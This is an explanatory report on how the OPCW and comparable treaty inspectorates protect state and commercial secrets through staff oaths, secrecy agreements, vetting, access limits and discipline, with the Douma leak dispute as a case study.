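# Personnel rules for international inspectors who hold state and commercial secrets

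## What do international inspectors see, and why do their personnel rules matter?

International inspectors are employees of treaty organisations who visit weapons sites, laboratories and factories to check that governments keep their disarmament commitments. This work gives them access to states' military secrets and private firms' commercial secrets. Their employers therefore need rules on whom to hire, what staff must keep confidential, which nationals may inspect which countries, what ties staff may have to governments and companies, and how long staff may remain employed. The main example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors enter private chemical plants as well as military sites.

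### The inspecting organisations

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since April 1997. The convention's members, the States Parties, may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they hold. Under *Article VIII*, all States Parties sit in a Conference, which meets every year and adopts the budget. An Executive Council of 41 members supervises the treaty's implementation between those meetings. The permanent staff, including the inspectors, form the Technical Secretariat, headed by a Director-General who may serve at most two four-year terms. The staff are international civil servants who answer only to the OPCW. They may not take instructions from any government, and governments must not try to influence them.

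The Secretariat finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Undeclared weapons remain a concern. In Syria, after the fall of the Assad government, OPCW experts visited 19 sites in 2025, took six samples and interviewed people who had worked in the old weapons programme. Inspectors visit industrial sites far more often. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget agreement to return to 241 industry inspections in 2027.

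Two other bodies, both in Vienna, serve as comparisons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to reactors, enrichment plants and fuel stores. They measure the nuclear material there and compare it with the state's accounts to detect any diversion to weapons.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is still only a preparatory commission because the treaty banning nuclear tests has not entered into force. Its staff run a worldwide network of stations that detect shock waves, sound waves and radioactive traces from explosions. On-site inspections can begin only when the treaty takes effect.

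### A routine inspection of a chemical plant

The Convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW watches a plant. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons and have little other use. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk. The OPCW also inspects plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

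*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for firms, describes an inspection of a Schedule 2 plant in Britain. The company gets at least 48 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors arrive, or up to six if they plan to take samples, and British officials meet them at the airport to check their passports, equipment and the mandate signed by the Director-General. An escort team, usually two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, stays with them throughout. The inspection may last 96 hours.

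The inspection starts with a company briefing of up to three hours, because the inspectors arrive knowing little or nothing about how the plant makes its products. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention advises its firms to include a simplified process flow diagram, which shows the steps that turn raw materials into the product, and to tell the team where the records are.

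When they walk the site, inspectors typically ask to see the declared production plant, control rooms, pilot plants, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and the first-aid room, where an inspector can learn from the medical supplies which poisons the management expects its workers to meet. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and conduct of inspections* (2021) lists feed lines, reaction vessels and control equipment among the things the team may view. A companion guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, tells firms to expect inspectors to follow the process lines through the plant. An experienced chemical engineer who does this and sees the instruments on the way may pick up the process parameters (the temperatures, pressures and quantities at which the process works well), which the firm may have spent years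 finding.

The paperwork exposes the business side. At a Schedule 2 site the inspectors check three past years of declarations, plus the current year to date, by means of a mass balance. The principle is simple bookkeeping:

opening stock + production + purchases = consumption + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

If a plant started with no stock of a chemical and made none, but bought 50 tonnes, used 42, sold 5 and lost 1 as waste, its warehouse should hold 2 tonnes. A shortfall would need explaining, because the missing material could have gone into a weapon. To check the figures, inspectors read production records, import and export papers, invoices and delivery notes. Those documents can also show who the plant's customers are and how much each buys.

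When inspectors want samples, site employees take them while the inspectors watch, and the analysis normally happens at the plant or nearby. Samples may go to an OPCW-designated laboratory only if that can't be arranged and the British authorities agree. The precaution makes sense because, besides showing whether a banned chemical is present, a sample may contain impurities and by-products that can give a specialist clues to how the manufacturer made the material.

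Companies can limit what inspectors see through "managed access". They may cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection, clear papers from desks, log off computers, turn off instrument displays or let only some of the inspectors into a sensitive area. The UK government advises firms to use these measures sparingly, because routine concealment invites suspicion and more questions. If a plant withholds too much, inspectors may also record an "uncertainty" in their report, which suggests to every other member that the state is in breach. Firms also have to know which of their information is secret, because US officials will not treat information as confidential business information unless the facility has identified it, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns.

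Before the team leaves, it drafts a report limited to facts that bear on compliance, and the company can point out errors and sensitive passages. British officials check that the inspectors' hard drives are blank and that no document leaves without the plant's consent, but nobody can check what the inspectors remember.

### Restricted, Protected, Highly Protected

The Policy on Confidentiality of the OPCW (2017) divides information that does reach the organisation into three classes, based on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give somebody else.

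| Class | Criterion: effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would prejudice the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or the interests of a state, a firm, a government body or an individual | General reports on verification; routine confidential correspondence |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage to any of these | Inspection reports and plans; unpublished technical information about processes and products; general cost information |
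| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to the Convention or its aims, or to the national security or commercial secrecy of those concerned | Samples and their analysis; process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; process parameters; detailed customer lists with quantities sold |

The examples are only a guide, because each state chooses the class of the confidential information it supplies. The same kind of annual declaration may be given any of the three classes, depending on how sensitive the state considers it. If a state reveals something sensitive to an inspector without giving it a class, the inspector must treat it as Highly Protected until told otherwise.

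Who may read a document depends on need to know, the rule that access follows from a person's task and not from rank. The document's classification determines how carefully the Secretariat must handle it and guard it from everyone else, but even a high classification does not by itself settle who may read it.

The most valuable material, such as flow diagrams, process data and customer lists, may stay at the plant, where inspectors consult it during the visit. The Secretariat never classifies this material because it never holds it, although the team must protect what it has seen to the Highly Protected standard. The secrets a competitor would most like to have may therefore be absent from the files in The Hague but remembered by a few inspectors. Locks, encryption and document registers cannot protect those memories. The policy does cover them, because it defines information to include anything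 a person acquires through the senses or simply by being on site.

### Why states accept the exposure

A treaty banning chemical weapons needs outside inspectors because governments would not trust each other to vouch for themselves. The same equipment can often make a pesticide or a weapon, so inspectors have to look inside factories, and governments have to let them. In exchange, the OPCW promises to look at no more than it needs and to protect what it finds. It says the disclosure needed for verification must be balanced by "credible reassurances" about confidentiality. Article VIII of the treaty requires the organisation to inspect in the least intrusive manner that still does the job, request only necessary data and take "every precaution" to protect what it learns about civil and military sites.

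The state makes this bargain, but the risk to trade secrets falls largely on firms that did not sign it. Spiez Laboratory's *Training on CWC Obligations for Industry* tells Swiss companies that the OPCW inspects Switzerland as a party to the treaty, and that the firm is only the site of the inspection. An American company may withhold its consent, but the government will then seek a warrant. Companies' confidence still matters because they can make an inspection slow and uninformative, or press their governments to narrow the inspectors' rights. A single bad leak could therefore do the OPCW more harm than the secret was worth. The criteria for all three classes of confidential information include damage to the Convention as well as to the information's owner.

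### Four kinds of insider

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access leaks, steals or misuses what they can reach, whether deliberately or carelessly. It helps an inspectorate to distinguish four types of insider, because a rule that stops one may have no effect on another.

*The careless employee* means no harm, but might leave a laptop on a train or tell a story at dinner that lets a listener from the industry recognise the plant. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, requires that staff receive regular security reminders and that managers consider each person's record of protecting secrets when they assess performance. These measures are well suited to preventing carelessness, but they are unlikely to stop a spy, who would take care to keep an excellent record.

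*The employee recruited by a government* passes on secrets deliberately, for money, out of patriotism or under threat. An intelligence service might want the layout of a rival's military site, or a production method for its own country's industry. The Staff Regulations of the OPCW (2018) require employees to inform the Director-General promptly if a government or other outsider tries to recruit them. This rule helps when an honest employee refuses an approach, but is of little use once someone has accepted one.

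*The employee who leaves for a competitor* may take secrets in memory without copying any documents. Suppose an inspector visits five plants that make the same product by different methods, then takes a job with a sixth manufacturer. Even the inspector would find it hard to separate general professional skill from particular confidential knowledge. The regulations forbid staff to use inside information "to private advantage" at any time. They also bar serving staff from managing, or holding a financial interest in, a business they could favour through their official position.

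*The employee who leaks on grounds of conscience* believes that the public ought to know something, perhaps that superiors have buried or distorted a finding. The motive may be the same integrity for which the organisation hired the person, and the disclosure may be accurate and still expose a state or a firm that had nothing to do with the dispute. The OPCW forbids staff to pass on unpublished information without the Director-General's authority, even after they have left, and makes no exception for good motives. A background check is a poor defence against this kind of leak, and an internal channel in which staff expect a fair hearing would probably do more.

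### Rules about people

Organisations can try to reduce these risks with five kinds of personnel rule. *Promises* bind the employee to silence, at the OPCW through an individual secrecy agreement. *Vetting and access* rules determine what the employer checks about a person and which secrets that person may see. *Nationality* rules determine who may work in the organisation and which states may refuse a particular inspector. Rules on *outside ties* cover staff on loan from governments and firms, business interests and later jobs. Limits on *length of service* require people to leave after a set time, seven years for most professional staff at the OPCW.

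All five must work within the hiring standard in Article VIII, paragraph 44, of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity" the "paramount consideration" in employing staff. The same paragraph requires "due regard" to recruitment "on as wide a geographical basis as possible" and limits the professional and clerical staff to citizens of States Parties. It also requires the Director-General to keep staff numbers to the minimum needed for the work.

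The wording gives merit priority over geography, but the two can conflict in practice. People who have handled nerve agents or run large chemical plants are not spread evenly around the world, so a Director-General who always appointed the most experienced applicant might recruit inspectors from a fairly small group of countries. Other members would then have reason to doubt that the inspectorate represented them. Recruiting more widely addresses that doubt but raises concerns about confidentiality, because some inspectors will be citizens of military rivals or commercial competitors of the places they inspect. Keeping the staff small limits how many people know any given secret, but it also means that each inspector sees more plants and that there are fewer posts for balancing merit and geography.

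## What does an OPCW inspector promise, and what happens if the promise is broken?

A new OPCW inspector takes an oath, accepts the staff regulations and signs a secrecy agreement. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex underlies all three. The obligations overlap, but they differ in how long they last and how the OPCW can enforce them. These differences matter most after an inspector has left, when the OPCW can no longer dismiss them.

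### From the oath to the secrecy agreement

The oath is part of the staff regulations, which the Conference adopts and the Director-General supplements with more detailed staff rules. In the version effective from January 2018 (OPCW, 2017), new employees swear or promise to do their work "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", with only the organisation's interests in view. They also promise to take no outside instructions about that work. The Director-General takes the oath aloud before the Conference. Everyone else takes it before the Director-General or a representative, or in writing. "Discretion" is the only word in the oath that touches on secrets, so it would be hard to discipline anyone for a leak under the oath alone.

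Regulation 1.4, which contains the ban on outside instructions and the duty to report recruitment attempts, applies to staff only in the performance of their duties. An inspector approached by an intelligence officer during a mission must therefore tell the Director-General. The regulation does not require a retired inspector to do the same, so a recruiter could avoid the reporting duty by waiting until the inspector retires.

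Regulation 1.6 contains the main duty of silence, which bans staff from passing on unpublished information, whether or not it is classified. Staff may not publish anything based on such information without the Director-General's written approval. They also may not tell any state, including their own, or any organisation or person outside the Secretariat what they have learned about a State Party through their work. For example, an Indian inspector who has visited a plant in Brazil may not brief officials in New Delhi about it, even if they ask and the inspector hopes to work for them again.

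The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex makes the same duty part of the treaty and expressly applies it to the Director-General as well as to inspectors and other staff. It also forbids inspectors to record anything they learn by chance on site that has no bearing on compliance. For example, an inspector who notices the plans for an unreleased product while checking a storage tank may not write them down. This protects the firm, but if the plans later reach a competitor, the OPCW's files will not show which inspector saw them.

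Paragraph 9 of the annex requires each employee to sign an individual secrecy agreement with the Secretariat, covering their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW (2015) has a standard text for this agreement, so the terms do not depend on what each recruit negotiates.

The regulations already forbid disclosure, so the separate agreement is probably useful because it gives the OPCW a personal, signed promise to show to a court. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, the Director-General should review the agreement for possible use in legal action whenever a breach is serious enough to consider prosecution. Investigators must also consider any violation of the agreement when they judge how serious a breach was.

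### Five years or for life?

The duties last for different periods:

| Obligation | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | Loyalty, independence and general discretion | No period given; the promise concerns the person's work as an international civil servant |
| Regulation 1.4 | Outside instructions and attempts to undermine loyalty | While the employee performs official duties |
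| Regulation 1.6 | Unpublished official information, classified or not | No end date |
| Confidentiality Annex, paragraph 7 | Confidential information and information about States Parties | No end date |
| Secrecy agreement | The employee's individual undertaking of secrecy | Employment plus five years |

Suppose an inspector left at the end of 2020 and told a manufacturer in 2024 the temperature at which a rival runs its reactor. This would break Regulation 1.6, the annex and the secrecy agreement. The same disclosure in 2027 would still break the regulation and the annex, but the secrecy agreement, the contract the OPCW could most easily rely on in court, would have expired.

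The OPCW could still impose its own penalties on the former inspector. The confidentiality policy allows the Director-General to issue a written censure, bar the person from future employment at the OPCW, and withdraw financial or other entitlements, such as those connected with the Provident Fund (the staff savings scheme). The policy sets no time limit on these measures, but they probably become less effective over time. A bar on returning matters little to someone who has retired or found a good job in industry, and the financial threat presumably shrinks once the fund has paid out.

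A censure can hurt a former inspector more if they apply to another treaty body than if they join a chemical company. Fishman (2021), in *Tip of the Month*, a legal column for international staff associations, warns that many international organisations share information about disciplinary sanctions with potential employers.

The annex gives no reason for choosing five years. Five years may be long enough to protect a customer list, since buyers and quantities change, but a production process or the layout of a military site can stay in use for decades. The annex requires the classification system to take account of how long information needs to stay confidential, yet the secrecy agreement applies one period to everything. A term that depended on the kind of information would fit the risk better, although an inspector who had visited a hundred sites might struggle to remember which promises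 were still in force. It would be simpler to make the agreement last as long as the duty in Regulation 1.6.

### From suspicion to dismissal

Under the OPCW's policy, any unauthorised disclosure of the organisation's information is a breach of confidentiality, regardless of intent or consequences. Staff can also violate the rules without disclosing anything, if they ignore the handling procedures and create a clear risk. For example, an inspector who leaves confidential papers in a hotel bar may have committed a violation even if nobody reads them.

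The Director-General must investigate when a State Party alleges a breach or when specific facts support a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules. The investigation begins with a review of the available evidence. If there is a prima facie case, meaning the evidence would support a finding of a breach if true, investigators can examine documents, interview staff in confidence and consult the state or firm concerned. When the case affects a state's interests, the Director-General notifies the Executive Council. Staff must supply relevant facts, but investigators may not use coercion.

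During the investigation, the Director-General may cut off a suspect's access to information or suspend the person, normally for no more than three months and with pay. The final report must assess whether the breach was deliberate, how much damage it did and whether anyone profited. The full report goes to the people and states directly involved, while other States Parties can request a version without the confidential details. If the investigators find no breach, the report must clear the accused.

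The OPCW's staff rules allow penalties for serving employees ranging from a written censure to demotion and dismissal. A serious breach of the confidentiality policy counts as serious misconduct, for which the Director-General can dismiss someone immediately and without a termination payment. For lesser penalties, the Director-General must normally consult a Joint Disciplinary Committee of three. The staff elect one member and the Director-General appoints the other two, choosing the chair from a list supplied by another internal board. The OPCW can also make employees repay losses it suffers because they were negligent or broke a rule.

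An employee can challenge the decision before an internal Appeals Council with the same mix of members. The council only advises the Director-General, who makes the final internal decision. After that, the employee can go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Its judges are the first people in this process who do not work under the Director-General.

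This arrangement suits cases where a firm's secrets have leaked, because the Director-General has good reason to find the culprit. It works less well when the leaked document accuses the Secretariat of misconduct, because the Director-General then investigates the breach, chooses the penalty and decides the internal appeal in a dispute about the organisation's own behaviour.

Former staff face a narrower range of penalties than serving staff but have even less protection. According to the OPCW's policy, the Director-General can censure them or withdraw their entitlements without seeking the advice of the Joint Disciplinary Committee.

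### Immunity, courts and compensation

International officials usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts. Without it, a government that disliked an inspection report could prosecute the inspector who wrote it. But immunity can also protect an inspector who sells secrets, so the Confidentiality Annex lets the Director-General waive it after a serious breach. The OPCW's policy limits waivers to cases where the investigation has established individual responsibility and the breach has caused damage. The employee may appeal the waiver.

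Former staff may keep immunity for what they did while employed, so an inspector who sold a process diagram before retiring could still need a waiver before standing trial. If the inspector sold the information only after leaving, immunity would probably not apply, and the harder task would be finding a country whose law makes the sale an offence.

Even after a waiver, a state must bring the prosecution, because the OPCW has no criminal court. States Parties should take measures that make this possible, but the policy leaves each of them to decide whether its own law applies. If a Kenyan inspector based in the Netherlands visited a plant in Japan and sold its secrets to a company in Mexico, all four states might claim the right to try the case, or each might decide that another state should do so.

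Negotiators saw this difficulty before the treaty took effect. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, which drafted the organisation's rules in the 1990s, had an expert group on confidentiality. The group's agenda included concurrent jurisdiction, where more than one state can try the same act. The group was also due to discuss further proposals on prosecuting people and companies in general and on compensating victims of a breach, but it recorded that nobody had yet made any on either subject. The resulting policy does not prescribe how states should handle jurisdiction or compensation, and suggests that they could deal with such matters in separate agreements with the OPCW.

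Compensation is the larger gap for industry. Under paragraph 22 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a manufacturer that lost €50 million in sales because of a leak could not recover the money from the OPCW. The staff rule on repayment would not help much either, because it covers the organisation's losses, not the company's. The firm would have to turn to its own government, or sue the leaker or the competitor that used the secret, and few inspectors could pay €50 million. Companies therefore have good reason to rely more on what they can conceal during the visit than on a remedy afterwards.

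The OPCW also has a Confidentiality Commission of 20 members, four from each of its five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The Commission considers disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW, confidentiality disputes that the Conference refers to it, and disputes that two states agree to bring. It cannot discipline an inspector, and an injured company has no right to bring a claim before it. It first tries mediation. If that fails, it can only make recommendations, unless two disputing states have agreed to binding arbitration.

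### The Douma disclosures

The best-known test of these rules involved a dispute over evidence, not a trade secret. In April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a town outside Damascus. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team attributed the attack to a Syrian air force helicopter. Two inspectors disputed how the organisation had handled the evidence, and internal documents supporting their objections became public.

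One of the two inspectors was Ian Henderson, a South African engineer with extensive military experience, according to the Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers*, which takes the inspectors' side. Henderson had studied two gas cylinders from the scene and thought they were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is strongly critical of both men, the OPCW said it left his study out of the report because the study bore on who was responsible, a question outside the mission's mandate. Managers therefore told Henderson to give it to the team that identified perpetrators. In May 2019, a group of activist academics published a leaked copy. Two days later the OPCW suspended Henderson, whose contract was about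 to end, and had him escorted from the building.

The other inspector, the chemist Brendan Whelan, wrote most of an early draft of the mission's findings and left in 2018 when his contract expired. In October 2019 he presented evidence under a pseudonym to an invited panel in Brussels. WikiLeaks published ten internal documents over the following weeks.

The OPCW's inquiry interviewed 29 witnesses. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan responded by asking about the investigation's procedure and scope. In its report, published in February 2020, the inquiry called the two men Inspector A and Inspector B and accused both of "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality", as Al-Bab recounts. It found that Whelan had disclosed confidential information to people who did not need to know it, and had mishandled such information in ways that risked further disclosure. It did not find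 enough evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's study. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told member states that the men were not whistleblowers but "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

Both men had left the organisation by then, so the OPCW could no longer dismiss them. It censured them and barred Whelan from ever working there again. The inquiry had taken about nine months. Because inspectors serve on fixed-term contracts, an investigation that long can easily end after a suspect has left, when the stronger penalties are no longer available.

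Whelan (2026) describes the dispute as one about scientific misconduct. In June 2018, Whelan and two colleagues consulted toxicologists in Germany who, by this account, ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. The final report did not mention their opinion. Whelan says the March 2019 letter to Arias was meant to challenge bias in the investigation and did not contest whether a chemical attack had occurred. After a second letter and a failed attempt to arrange a meeting, Arias replied in June with a reminder of the secrecy agreement. In August, Whelan asked two former colleagues to help raise the matter, and they forwarded the message to the Director-General's chief of staff. The answer was that Arias had instructed staff "to not engage with this person".

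Other evidence weighs against parts of this account. Al-Bab reports that the final report dealt with most of the material from the early draft. It also reports that, according to the OPCW, Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report published in 2018. The OPCW's 2023 investigation consulted a different toxicologist, who considered the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Even so, an inspector who is wrong about the cause of the deaths may still have a fair complaint that a report left out contrary expert advice.

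The case also raised a problem about internal complaints, because Whelan could hardly explain what the report had omitted without describing it. Maté (2026), in *Highly protected OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons*, an article sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the OPCW counted his letters of March and April 2019 among the alleged breaches. They contained information from the toxicologists that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected. The recipient was the Director-General, who is responsible for all the organisation's secrets, but the letters may still have met the policy's broad definition of a breach, since someone can violate the handling procedures by sending classified information insecurely, even to a person entitled to read it.

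Whelan challenged the sanction and eventually won on procedure. According to *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a summary by Almassian, a commentator who supports Whelan, the ILO tribunal set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 decisions because the organisation had not properly informed him of the charges. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs, and it did not decide who was right about Douma. Transcend, a website that republished Maté's article, links to the ruling as Judgment No. 5122. The OPCW had originally told Whelan that it suspected him of leaking Henderson's study, but the inquiry then faulted him for other disclosures, and that change may have contributed to the problem. The confidentiality policy let the Director-General punish a former employee without consulting the disciplinary committee. The committee might have noticed the fault before the sanction took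 effect, but it instead took more than five years to correct.

The case did not test the five-year limit, because the alleged breaches all took place within about a year of Whelan leaving the OPCW. The secrecy agreement would have expired in 2023, so when Whelan wrote about the toxicologists in 2026, only Regulation 1.6 and the annex could still have applied. Regulation 1.6(a) does not cover information that is already public, but it does not specify whether leaked information counts as public.

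### Where can an inspector take a concern?

An inspector who believes a superior has distorted a finding must usually reveal confidential information to prove it, and the rules let few people receive that information. The Director-General can receive it but may be defending the report in question. Member states oversee the organisation, but staff may not give them information about a State Party on their own initiative. When the Brussels panel called on the Douma investigators to report their differing views to a forum of States Parties, it was therefore asking them to do something Regulation 1.6 forbids without authorisation.

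Under the OPCW's staff rules, staff can appeal against decisions that affect their employment, and an independent mediator can help with work-related disputes. Neither channel lets an inspector ask an outside scientist whether a report has ignored important evidence. The Office of Internal Oversight audits the confidentiality system separately from the units that run it, but the breach procedures give it no role in settling scientific disagreements. The procedures also contain no exemption for whistleblowers, although an inspector's motive can affect how serious the breach appears, since investigators consider private gain.

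A whistleblower policy alone might not solve this. At the World Health Organization (WHO), Francesco Zambon reported demotion and isolation after the organisation withdrew a report within a day of putting it online. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* criticises two internal proceedings for not recognising him as a whistleblower, even though the WHO's own appeal board had considered him most likely entitled to protection. The ILO tribunal then ruled against him. The network campaigns for whistleblowers and its statement gives their side of the case, but the case suggests that protection is uncertain if the employer must first agree that the complaint qualifies.

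An inspectorate could reduce the pressure to leak by letting inspectors attach a signed dissent to the classified version of their team's report. Governments entitled to read the report would then see the disagreement without anyone sending documents to the press. The Conference could also appoint a reviewer from outside the Secretariat to handle complaints about suppressed evidence. The reviewer would have access to the most sensitive material, a secure way to receive it and a deadline for answering in writing. Former staff would need access to the reviewer for at least a few years after leaving, since Whelan first saw the final Douma report after he had left. One more person would see the secrets, and some inspectors would use the process to reopen arguments they had fairly lost. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because an inspector with nowhere else to go may give the same documents to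 a newspaper.

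## How are inspectors vetted, and how is their access to secrets limited?

Secrecy agreements and penalties bind only people the OPCW has already hired. An employer can also vet applicants to try to screen out likely leakers, or arrange the work so that each employee sees few secrets. The OPCW's published rules provide for fairly light vetting and much stricter limits on access.

### Checks before hiring

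Applicants to the OPCW certify that their information is correct and consent to a background check. According to the application form, the check is meant to verify "the information submitted". Under the OPCW's staff rules, applicants must also declare every citizenship they hold, and the Director-General may verify this and all their other data "by every possible means". This power is broad, but it starts from what the candidate wrote, so there is no statement to verify if a candidate never mentions a large gambling debt or a brother in an intelligence service.

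According to the OPCW's *Senior Talent Acquisition Assistant (GS-5)*, a notice for a junior recruitment post, the assistant supports about 20 recruitments a year and checks references and educational credentials "as appropriate", so the OPCW may not contact every future inspector's referees. Offers of fixed-term jobs also depend on a satisfactory report on the candidate's health from the OPCW's medical officer. New staff then serve six months' probation.

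OPCW Staff Rule 1.2.01(c) lets the Director-General ask employees at any time about facts from before their appointment that bear on their suitability, or about their integrity and conduct since. Suppose the OPCW hired a chemist who had once lost a job for selling an employer's formulas and had left that job off the application. The Director-General could demand an explanation two years later, but would have no reason to ask unless someone had heard about it.

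Under Rule 1.9.01, staff must immediately report any arrest, criminal charge, court summons as a defendant or conviction, except for minor traffic offences. They must also give notice before they change citizenship or take up permanent residence in another country, since either could create a new loyalty. All these rules depend on the employee's honesty, because the OPCW has no police database to check for unreported arrests. The consolidated rules took effect in January 2018 and are evidently still in use, since the Executive Council amended one of them in July 2025 (OPCW, *Amendment to Interim Staff Rule 8.1.01(C)*, 2025).

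The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies a candidate's degrees and employment history before appointment and checks that the university is accredited, according to its *Professional staff* page. It takes up references for candidates under closer consideration, but won't contact a current employer without permission if the candidate has objected. This is fair to candidates, who may not get the job, but the current employer often knows most about recent problems. The IAEA's 2025 vacancy notice for inspectors, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, states that serious candidates "may be subject to reference and background checks". It also requires a satisfactory medical report and medical clearance for work around radioactive material. The notice does not define a background check or mention a security clearance.

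In a security investigation, officials look into a person's life for signs of disloyalty, dishonesty or vulnerability to pressure, including signs the person has not disclosed. The OPCW's staff rules on appointment do not provide for one, and the general conditions in its *Recruitment Information* do not mention one. Nor does a 2025 vacancy notice for the head of its Confidentiality and Information Security Section, who audits the secure computer network and investigates security incidents. Candidates for that post need experience supervising work in an environment classified at least SECRET. Someone with that experience has probably held a national clearance, so the OPCW may benefit indirectly from a government's earlier investigation. The Director-General's internal directives may also contain checks that the public documents leave out.

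Other published notices go further. The *Privacy Notice* of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, tells shortlisted candidates that they must provide information about criminal proceedings and serious professional misconduct. The OPCW's *Procurement Privacy Notice* (2023), which covers people who work for its suppliers, says the OPCW may share their data with companies that run credit, background or criminal records checks. The OPCW could presumably buy the same service for inspectors, who see far more sensitive information than most suppliers do.

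### The candidate's own government

A government can vet someone by searching police and court records, asking its intelligence service about foreign contacts and sending investigators to talk to former colleagues. The OPCW has no police force or intelligence service, and it recruits from all over the world. According to an OPCW vacancy notice, the head of its security office liaises with the security agencies of the UN and the host nation, but this is for the safety of staff in The Hague and on missions. Dutch police would in any case know little about a chemist who had just moved from Karachi.

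The candidate's own government usually has the best information about the candidate. It is also the government most likely to recruit them as a spy, because it shares a language with them, may have employed them before and can reach their family. If it has already recruited them, it will certify that their record is clean. A government could also give a poor report on an honest scientist who had criticised its ministers. The OPCW would have trouble detecting either lie, since it asked the government for information it lacked.

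American loyalty checks in the 1950s showed another danger. A US board sent questionnaires to Americans working for UN bodies, and an employee of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, refused to answer. UNESCO's Director-General declined to renew the employee's contract because he said the refusal cast doubt on the employee's integrity. In *Duberg v. UNESCO* (1955), the ILO tribunal, which now also hears OPCW staff cases, ruled for the employee. The judges did not accept that an international official's refusal to answer his own government's questions about his loyalties was a sound reason to doubt his integrity.

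The ruling suggests that the OPCW would have a weak case if it dropped a serving inspector for refusing a check by their home country. It would probably be safer to make such a check a condition of every job offer, with the OPCW judging the result. Even so, applicants would know that their own government had some influence over whether they became international civil servants.

### National clearances in the EU and NATO

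Some international institutions rely on national investigations. Under the security rules that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2013 (Decision 2013/488/EU), when an official needs to see EU information classified Confidential or higher, the Council's secretariat asks the security authority of the official's own country to investigate. That authority looks at matters such as criminal convictions, foreign contacts, debts and addictions, then decides whether to give an assurance that the official can be trusted with information up to a certain level. The EU institution can authorise access only if it receives the assurance. The official must also need the information for their work and acknowledge the security rules after a briefing.

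The investigation must be repeated at least every five years for the highest level and every ten years for the two below it. Repeat investigations can catch changes in people's debts, health and loyalties that a check at hiring would miss.

Each NATO ally investigates its own citizens, and the others accept the result for information classified NATO Confidential or higher. Germany can accept a Portuguese clearance because the two governments have agreed on minimum standards, share most of the secrets concerned and would both suffer from a leak to Moscow. Portugal therefore has little reason to clear someone it knows to be a spy.

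The arrangement can still fail badly. Herman Simm worked for Russian intelligence while running Estonia's national security authority, the office responsible for protecting NATO secrets there and clearing people to see them. Allies that accepted Estonian clearances were therefore relying on an office run by a Russian agent. An Estonian court convicted Simm of treason in 2009 and sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

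If the OPCW relied on national security clearances, it would have trouble well before any inspector betrayed a secret, because some members would not trust clearances issued by others. The Convention's 193 members include India and Pakistan, as well as the United States, Russia and Iran. An Iranian certificate would not reassure the US government about an Iranian inspector, and might make it more suspicious. Ukraine would have the same doubts about a Russian inspector cleared by Russia. The members also don't share a standard for background investigations, and some probably lack an office able to carry one out. If the OPCW accepted clearances only from countries with strong systems, it would find it harder to recruit on the wide geographical basis set out in the treaty.

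A clearance requirement would also let a government end its citizen's career at the OPCW by withdrawing the clearance. An inspector who had to renew a clearance every five years might hesitate to sign a report that embarrassed their own government. This risk is tolerable for the EU and NATO, whose staff seldom inspect the states that clear them, but an inspectorate would be giving this power to the governments its staff investigate.

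### A new analyst's first file

At the OPCW, a "clearance" is permission for a named person to see a defined body of confidential information, whereas a national clearance usually means that a person has passed an investigation. The OPCW's rules concentrate on how much information that permission should cover.

Suppose the OPCW appoints a Chilean chemical engineer as an evaluation officer from 1 September. According to the OPCW's vacancy notice *Evaluation Officer P-3* (2024), the officer checks the declarations that governments submit about their chemical activities, reports inconsistencies and follows them up with the states concerned. The engineer's first assignment will be to check a declaration from South Korea about a plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical.

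Each post at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a formal description, set before anyone applies, that specifies what confidential information its holder needs. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, managers must pay close attention to this description when they decide what the holder needs to know. The Secretariat's confidentiality staff also maintain a Statement of Access to Confidential Information for every employee, according to an OPCW job notice.

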